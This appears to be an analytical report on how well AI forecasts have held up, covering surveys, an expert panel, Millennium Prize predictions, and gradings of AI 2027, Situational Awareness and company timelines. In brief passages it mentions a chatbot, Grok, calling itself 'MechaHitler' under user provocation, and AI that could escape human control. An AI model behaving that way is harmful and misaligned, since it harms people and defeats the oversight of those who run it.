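The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3 came out, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

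Respondents who explained their low Cybench forecasts often hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny. Some who expected a big rise in public concern thought job losses and fears about safety would cause it, but these had not yet done so.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for between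 a fifth and two fifths of the shortfall. The rest is due to respondents underestimating growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 77% of the 906 usable ranges contained the result, so respondents were well calibrated on average. But coverage varied from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue, where respondents were overconfident. At most four in ten of those who answered a question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

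The two exercises don't show that forecasters had learned to predict AI, because the later group had an easier task. The AI Digest's respondents looked one year ahead, while the tournament's participants looked about three years ahead. American transit planners also had an easier task when their agency began scoring opening-year forecasts. The AI Digest has also opened a survey for 2026, but its results won't be available until the year is over.

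### When the yardstick changes

Four more questions in the AI Digest survey depended on a scale that OpenAI controlled. Under its 2023 safety framework, the company rated its models' risk in four categories as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025:

| Category | Change | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
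| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

A model could earn the "high" rating on weapons either by inventing a truly new threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, and they may have been right. But Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the second condition.

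OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the AI Digest could not score the question about it. On the other three questions, the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The average over four questions would have been 0.28 if the persuasion rating had risen and 0.23 if it had stayed at medium. Four questions can establish little when one missing answer determines whether the group did better or worse than answering 50% each time.

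Voiding the question was fair to the forecasters. There is no sign that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid a bad rating, but a company could do that, and the remaining questions would then make AI look safer than it was. Organisers can guard against this by saving the original definition and naming people who will apply it if the company stops using it. At the least, they should publish how many questions they voided and why.

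Some of the measures changed, but nobody voided the questions that used them. The makers of OSWorld replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from largely different tests. The AI Digest's organisers also raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written its analysis. On FrontierMath, the 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's figures decided the outcome, and its tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out two newer models that might have done better. The forecasts were good, but the data aren't reliable enough to draw conclusions from differences of two or three percent.

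### Short-run accuracy and extinction risk

One aim of the tournament was to find out whether accuracy on near-term questions could help settle arguments about human extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. Nobody can score those forecasts now, but an official might reasonably prefer the forecaster with the better record on questions that have already been resolved.

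The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' views on risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as likely as inaccurate ones to be alarmed, so using only the most accurate forecasters' answers would not have changed the estimate of extinction risk much.

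Good short-run forecasters may still be better than others at judging extinction risk. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about extinction risk, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are correct. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what the more accurate forecasters believe about the risk.

The test could also have missed a modest link, although its result is good evidence against a strong one. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck, which makes real relationships harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and belief in high risk were 0.25, and skill explained 30% of the differences in scores. The expected correlation between scores and that belief would then be 0.25 × √0.30, or about 0.14, which is too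 small to distinguish from chance.

The AI Digest survey produced a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts for AI tests than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts for the five tests scored slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests why such scores do so little to settle disagreements. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects human-level AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, does. A large part of their disagreement is about how much test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. So two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Similarly, people who disagree about extinction may differ over whether advanced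 AI could escape human control, which a question about mathematics scores doesn't test.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who designed the tournament, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. Waiting until 2100 would barely help, because the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, the forecaster who said 5% would get a Brier score of 0.0025 and the one who said 0.1% would get 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, and one good outcome can't show whether the danger was real.

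For now, a government that wants to know the risk of extinction can't just ask whoever did best in a tournament. It has to examine the arguments and look for nearer events to which people who are worried about extinction and people who aren't give clearly different probabilities. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and a few are of this kind. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom is independent of the forecasters, but the answer will depend on one person's idea of AGI.

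### A panel that answers every month

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gives it far more questions to score. The panel started in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

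Each question comes with background facts and, usually, a rule for settling it. For many quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the result, and explain their reasons. The organisers also planned for changes to the measures they rely on. If Epoch AI alters the FrontierMath problems, for instance, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version, and if that is impossible it will consult at least three outside experts.

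The panel's first report contained a serious mistake about its most quotable question. Panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and can finish years of research in days, weeks or months. The organisers asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality, but the report presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario itself.

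An expected share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23% while believing that "rapid" had no chance of winning. Another might think the whole panel will agree, with a 23% chance that it agrees on "rapid", and would also answer 23%. If 80% of panellists choose "rapid" in 2030, the forecast share will have been 57 percentage points too low, but it can't be given a Brier score, because Brier scores are for probabilities.

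Readers could spot the mistake within days of publication in November 2025 because the report included the full text of the question, and the institute corrected its wording later that month. Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters, made a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* about a survey from early 2026 on when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. It said the institute's summary left out important qualifications in the full report. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

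One of the panel's forecasts was clearly too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so the score can change sharply.

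In spring 2026 the organisers repeated a question for the first time. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale from the writer Nate Silver, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain the increases.

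Nobody will score those answers, however, because the organisers announced at the start that they would not settle the question, which they considered too subjective. The answers can show that opinions moved, but not whether they moved closer to the truth. The same survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats all but the best tenth of professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. An auditor could in principle test for such a system, but the organisers will settle the question by asking whether more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists.

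The panel was still running after that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the panel's tenth survey, on the possible benefits of AI. That survey followed one on catastrophes, authoritarian government and cybercrime.

### The Millennium Prize question

The panel's forecasts about mathematics have already been tested. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve another of the problems, or substantially help to. The median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

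A simple baseline, the past rate of one solution in 25 years, gives similar numbers for the first two dates. At that rate, or 4% a year, the chance of another solution, with or without AI, would have been about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert in effect expected little from AI before the 2030s. Many experts with low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep new ideas that current AI could not produce. Those with high forecasts pointed to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

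AI helped to solve two Millennium Prize Problems within 15 months of the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it within 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer code and that two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

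That seems to settle the forecast for 2027, but under the panel's rules the answer is no unless there are credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that Clay will not award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still lacks a full explanation for human readers.

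The panel's organisers could reasonably treat Clay's praise as the report they need, since their rule doesn't mention the prize. They could also decide that Clay has not reported a solution until it accepts one. Clay's own rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so on that stricter reading the answer for 2027 would almost certainly be no. The choice turns the ranking of the forecasters upside down:

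| Expert's position in the panel | Chance given for 2027 | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Upper quartile | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Top tenth begins | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The words "substantially help" also require judgment, because a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and that the solution probably needed it. Alpöge describes steering the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. On Navier–Stokes, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper presents the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that one mathematician had questioned whether OpenAI used ideas from his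 unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied it, but later credited both mathematicians for related work done at the same time. Both results would probably pass the test, though any panel would find it hard to settle a dispute about where the ideas came from.

The strict reading follows Clay's procedures, and forecasters who had studied them deserve some credit. Several gave low probabilities for 2027 because of the two-year wait. But most people who read the forecast will take it as a statement about what AI can do, and for them the proofs are the outcome that matters. Under the strict reading alone, an expert who said 3% believing that AI would never manage the mathematics could get a nearly perfect score because of the waiting period. The organisers could publish both scores and label them clearly.

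## AI scenarios graded by their authors and readers

The expert panel set rules for settling most of its questions before anyone answered them. Some of the best-known AI forecasts have no such rules, because they are stories or essays. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at nearly everything) by the end of that year. They tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" because claims about the future are often vague.

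In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the five authors, graded the part of the scenario set in 2025. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantities they could measure. The same data could support figures from 58% to 84%. They regraded the scenario in August and got about 75%, but they had also changed which predictions they counted.

### How the pace measure works

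*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) measures the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, reached $500 billion in October, about six months after publication. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of between a third and a half, depending on the exact dates. The authors' own figure was 44%.

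Grading a forecast by pace can give a very different impression from grading it by percent difference. The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, only 12% below the forecast. But the score had risen by 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace was about a fifth of what they predicted. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while theirs missed by 10.5.

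The authors also use pace to revise their dates. The scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the climb would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations assume that the scenario's events will happen in the order described, only at a different speed.

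### Combining fifteen predictions

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on pace. The authors grouped the predictions into categories so that computing power would not make up almost half of the result.

Suppose the seven computing predictions ran at 100% of the forecast pace and the other eight at 50%. The average across all fifteen predictions would be 73%. If the computing predictions formed one category and the other eight formed four, the average across categories would be 60%.

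The table shows the results the authors got from each method, with the dates that follow if the pace stays constant:

| Method | Pace | Climb to superintelligence begins | Climb ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

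The choice of average moves the start by almost a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred categories because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it. That is a good reason, though the choice made their scenario look less accurate. In 2020, the US transit agency instead put its most flattering average first.

### Which forecast to score

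The research group METR measures AI's "time horizon" on programming tasks. The 80% horizon is the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At the end of 2025, this horizon was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace, depending on what counts as the forecast. The higher figure uses a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, among those that produce a superhuman programmer in March 2027. The lower figure uses the graph they had actually shared, which contained an error.

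An auditor who scores forecasts as recorded would use the graph, because readers saw it. The authors could fairly answer that the graph did not show their model's prediction. They published both figures, so readers can choose between them.

The starting point caused a different problem for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. Suppose forecasters believe that AI has made this work 1.3 times as fast and expect 1.5 times by the end of the year, but later learn that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. They predicted the size of the increase correctly, but measured from their original starting point, uplift has not increased. Kokotajlo and Lifland were in nearly this position, because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025 after publishing.

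Their figure for uplift was 17%, which a writer at the blog Second Thoughts read as 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower start. Lifland replied that the pace was "17% slower than we predicted", which would make it 83% of the predicted pace. This was probably a slip, since the authors later said the pace of uplift was far below the others. When two graders describe their own figure so differently, readers need to see the calculation as well as the result.

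### Grading sentences

The authors also judged most of the scenario's unquantified predictions to be on pace, but admitted some clear misses. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors estimate the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. They gave themselves little credit for a long passage on how companies train their models, because it was already true when they published it.

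Other verdicts depended on a generous reading. In the scenario, programming AIs take instructions through the office chat services Slack and Teams. The authors did not see especially heavy use of those services, but thought the "spirit of the prediction" was correct because people were letting AI work more independently. They had also written that AI in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". The authors left that verdict open because users had partly provoked Grok, and a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoked.

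Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post found more wording of this kind. The authors had counted the prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models as a success, but one reader had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week. Another reader objected to their verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The authors relied on safety ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher rating.

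In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones are more useful, even when each is unlikely. Counting correct sentences therefore favors vague forecasts.

### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% in its calculations. Some of the increase since February reflects real events. Between those months, Lifland wrote that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and that their valuations, previously at 44% of the scenario's pace, were about on trend.

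But the authors had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. They left out a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data, and split uplift into two measures. The two headline figures cover different predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

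The largest miss was on public attention to AI, which the authors had measured with a single opinion survey. Respondents to the AI Digest's 2025 survey had made a similar mistake. The authors wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on another copy of the post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them suggested that they should perhaps have left the category out, because public attention does not make AI improve faster. A reader trusted the survey more than the authors' impressions, replying that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. Leaving the category out makes sense if the purpose is to estimate dates, but the suggestion came only after the prediction had failed, and following it would have raised the authors' score.

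Another miss was the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The authors saw no sign of this. They judged a different prediction, that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, "basically right". One copy of the post puts the measured gap at about seven months and the other at about four, but both give the same verdict. Nobody had said in advance how far from six months the gap could be before the prediction counted as wrong.

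The regrading had a small practical effect. Kokotajlo moved one forecast, for the date when AI could replace a leading company's programmers, a month earlier because of the 75% figure. Three other methods had already given similar dates.

According to the same post, the group had never settled whether its forecast dates allowed for political or other delays. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be no delays. From August the dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a government or company slows development, an auditor will no longer be able to score the dates in the ordinary way.

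### Outside verdicts on AI 2027

Praise from people who had disagreed with the authors carries more weight than the authors' own verdict. Before publication, forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario and concluded that superhuman programmers would arrive later than it projected. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

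A reader's review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, shows that outsiders can be more lenient than the authors. The makers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, revised it after the scenario came out, so the reader used the new version. An AI scored 62% on it in late September 2025, against a forecast of 65% for August, and the reader called the forecast "remarkably accurate". The reader thought the two versions were about equally hard, but did not test this.

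*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared the scenario with other forecasts and ranked it among the most accurate. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, or 71% more. Most of the other forecasts were also too low, including several of Todd's own. But Todd relied on the scenario authors' own estimate of its overall accuracy, 70–90%, so the ranking is not an independent check.

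Todd's figures also cast doubt on the best result in the February grading, a pace of 1.04 for programming tasks. The model path behind that result reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, but AI reached three hours only in April 2026. The path is shallow at first and then rises more than fortyfold in a year, so AI only had to match the shallow part to be on pace at the end of 2025. In October Todd thought a forecast of six hours by December was on track, a twentieth of the 120 hours. The authors' newer model has a path for the same scenario that reaches about a year by the end of 2026, so the next graders will again have to decide which forecast to score. They may also lack a reliable measurement, since very long tasks are hard to test.

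Second Thoughts made the related argument that people who expect an explosion in AI's abilities and people who expect slower, messier change predict much the same things until AI is very capable. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, but accepted that it would have to be interpreted carefully. If Second Thoughts is mostly right, a good grade for 2025 only weakly supports the scenario's account of 2027.

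The errors may also be more common in political predictions than in technical ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found the scenario's technical predictions roughly on track and its political ones worse. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), had a similar record. It correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into assistants that act for their users, but wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines.

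### Two scorecards for one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's Claude check the main claims against evidence up to March 2026 and had Google's Gemini criticise the results. A forum user called Edison published *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* in June 2026.

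| Prediction | Harris | Edison |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing | Ahead of forecast | On track |
| AI's abilities | Test scores broadly as expected, but no "shocking leap" | On track |
| Open models fall behind | Wrong | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved | Open |
| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Government response behind, deadline not reached | Open |

The two scorecards agree closely, but they are not independent. Harris's inspired Edison's, and Claude helped with both. Edison improved on the method by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

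Edison's totals (three of eight predictions on track, one wrong) also depend on how the grader divides the essay into predictions. Aschenbrenner's forecast of Chinese competition, for example, can count as one prediction or as separate ones about chips, electricity and espionage.

Harris's readers disputed two of the verdicts, including the one on Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Harris first called this the clearest miss because the best figure was $60 billion. He softened the wording after a reader replied that this was within a factor of two and that it was not yet April. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, so the verdict now seems to depend on whether the forecast was for one company or several.

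The other dispute was about whether there was an arms race. Harris thought competition had intensified as predicted, but one reader saw no arms race at all, and another saw stronger Chinese companies without a major push by their government. They disagreed more about what counts as an arms race than about the facts, and the essay had no rule for deciding. Harris added a section on China after the first complaint.

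### A yearly report with a running score

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has stricter rules. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. In the following edition, its authors mark each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a reason, without editing the original wording. They counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025.

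A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example by foreseeing a trend but naming the wrong company as its leader. The success rate is 48% with no credit for partials and 57% with half credit, and it would be 67% with full credit. The choice matters most for the 2025 predictions, where two hits, five partials and three misses could give a success rate of 20%, 45% or 70%.

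The authors grade timing strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022. Under the pace measure, a one-year prediction that took four years to come true would have scored 25% instead of zero.

Up to the 2024 edition, predictions about industry scored 75% with half credit, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38%. This partly supports Nardo's view that technology is easier to predict than politics, but predictions about policy scored 67%. The groups are small, with four predictions each on geopolitics and investment, and the breakdown covers 57 of the 59 predictions graded by then.

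The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because many of their predictions are about unusual events. Being right 48% of the time is excellent if such events happen one time in five, but poor if the authors mostly chose events that were already likely. Readers can't tell which is the case because the authors gave no probabilities.

### Why forecasters grade themselves

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their scenario mainly to improve their own forecasts. They see this as an extra way to estimate dates, in which they write a detailed scenario, later measure how fast events are following it, and adjust their estimates. The State of AI Report says that most yearly predictions about AI go unchecked. It admits to grading its own predictions, advises readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion", and gives its reasons so that others can dispute a verdict.

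All of them have a stake in the result. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. The group also proposes regulations, and a good record makes its advice more persuasive. But the February grading was not obviously generous. One reader posted a regrading by ChatGPT that gave 70%, and another reader estimated 75–80%. Ray Kurzweil, in contrast, graded his own predictions and counted about twice as large a share correct as outside volunteers did.

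The lack of probabilities is harder to fix afterwards. *AI 2027* described 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but its authors' median dates were later. They therefore thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story, so a pace below 100% doesn't necessarily show that they were overconfident. Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. If that meant mid-2030 and progress were steady, Lifland was expecting a pace of about 37%. A pace of 65% is slower than in the story but faster than Lifland's median implied.

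## Timelines stated by AI companies and required by regulators

Leaders of AI companies say when they expect AI to reach certain abilities, and governments and investors act on these statements. Few of the stated dates have passed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, but this had not happened by then. OpenAI aimed to build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and announced that it had done so, but it relied on its own definition and measurements.

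A European code of practice now asks companies to estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels of ability. The companies give these estimates to a regulator confidentially, and the code doesn't require anyone to compare the estimates with what later happens.

### Six dated statements

| Statement | Kind | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | Forecast | June to September 2025 | Missed |
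| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | Possibility | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern | Target | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a full AI researcher | Target | March 2028 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026: AGI in two to three years | Forecast | 2028 to 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg, November 2026: 65% chance of "minimal AGI" | Probability | Before 2028 | Open |

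Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's forecast in stronger terms than he had used. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI wrote essentially all of it. Fortune gave the first part as 90% of "all the code produced", and its photo caption dropped the "may" from the second. Amodei also mentioned "70 or 80 percent confidence", but he was referring to AI matching Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years, so an auditor can't apply that figure to the forecast about code.

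"The code" could mean all new code or only the code at companies like Anthropic. Amodei was answering a question about jobs, which suggests the wider meaning. No public body counts who writes the world's code. Employers have the evidence in their own archives, but AI's share depends on which lines they count. If AI drafts 900 lines of a program and people write 100, but the programmers keep only 300 of the AI's lines, AI wrote 90% of the drafted lines and 75% of the finished program.

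The wider forecast missed by too much for such details to matter. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a public ledger of predictions, puts AI's share of production code at 27–41%, less than half of what Amodei expected. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but an auditor would need those companies' records from September 2025 to score the narrower version of the forecast.

OpenAI's dates were targets, though some reports presented them as predictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher". Altman also warned that the company might completely fail to meet its goal. The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", and another report had the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*.

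A company can sensibly set a target that it has only a 40% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date may speed up the work. Missing the target doesn't make its leaders bad forecasters. A company also has more influence over whether it meets a target than a forecaster has over an event, because it can put more money and staff into the work or define the target in a way that makes it easy to meet.

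OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) declared the first target met "according to our measurements". When OpenAI set the target, TechRadar asked what an "AI research intern" would be. The paper defined it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August they were running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The more relevant evidence is that agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January. An AI system judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

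Those interventions don't disprove the claim, since the definition allows for human direction. But an auditor would want the success rate on tasks lasting several days, and a limit on how much human help is allowed. The target was probably met, since AI agents can now finish day-long software tasks. OpenAI holds the data that could confirm it.

There is still time to agree on a test for the 2028 target. OpenAI now describes an automated researcher as one that works under human supervision to advance AI and make it safer, but that description includes no standard for how much it must achieve.

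The AGI forecasts are harder to settle. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. It gives his earlier estimate as 50% "by 2028". The news site Digg reported in November 2026 that his provisional estimate was 65% "before 2028". An auditor would have to ask whether both deadlines are the end of 2027. If they are, the older estimate will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not minimal AGI arrives in time. The newer one will score 0.12 if it does and 0.42 if it doesn't.

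Company leaders disagree on whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. In November, Legg thought there was about a one-in-three chance that even minimal AGI would not arrive before 2028.

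Even on an agreed test, a model's score can depend on how it is run. On a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted these claims, scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps.

Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. To pass, a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Most people could not do this, so Hassabis and Legg could both be right about "AGI" and be referring to events years apart.

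### Reasons to name an early or a late date

Stating an early date helps a company raise money. OpenAI announced its research targets on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports the targets alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. A plan of that size is easier to defend if AI that can do research is two years away rather than twenty. The timing doesn't show that Altman doubted the dates.

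Early dates can also attract staff. According to Aigazine, Legg gave the 50% estimate while advertising for a senior economist to study the economy after AGI. The job also suggests that the forecast was sincere, because the company was prepared to pay someone to plan for it coming true.

People who want to warn the public have a different reason to name an early date. Amodei made the forecast about code while expressing concern about jobs, and someone who fears a danger may prefer to warn too soon rather than too late. But Fortune quotes Huang as saying that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe in AI's progress and governments aren't alarmed by it.

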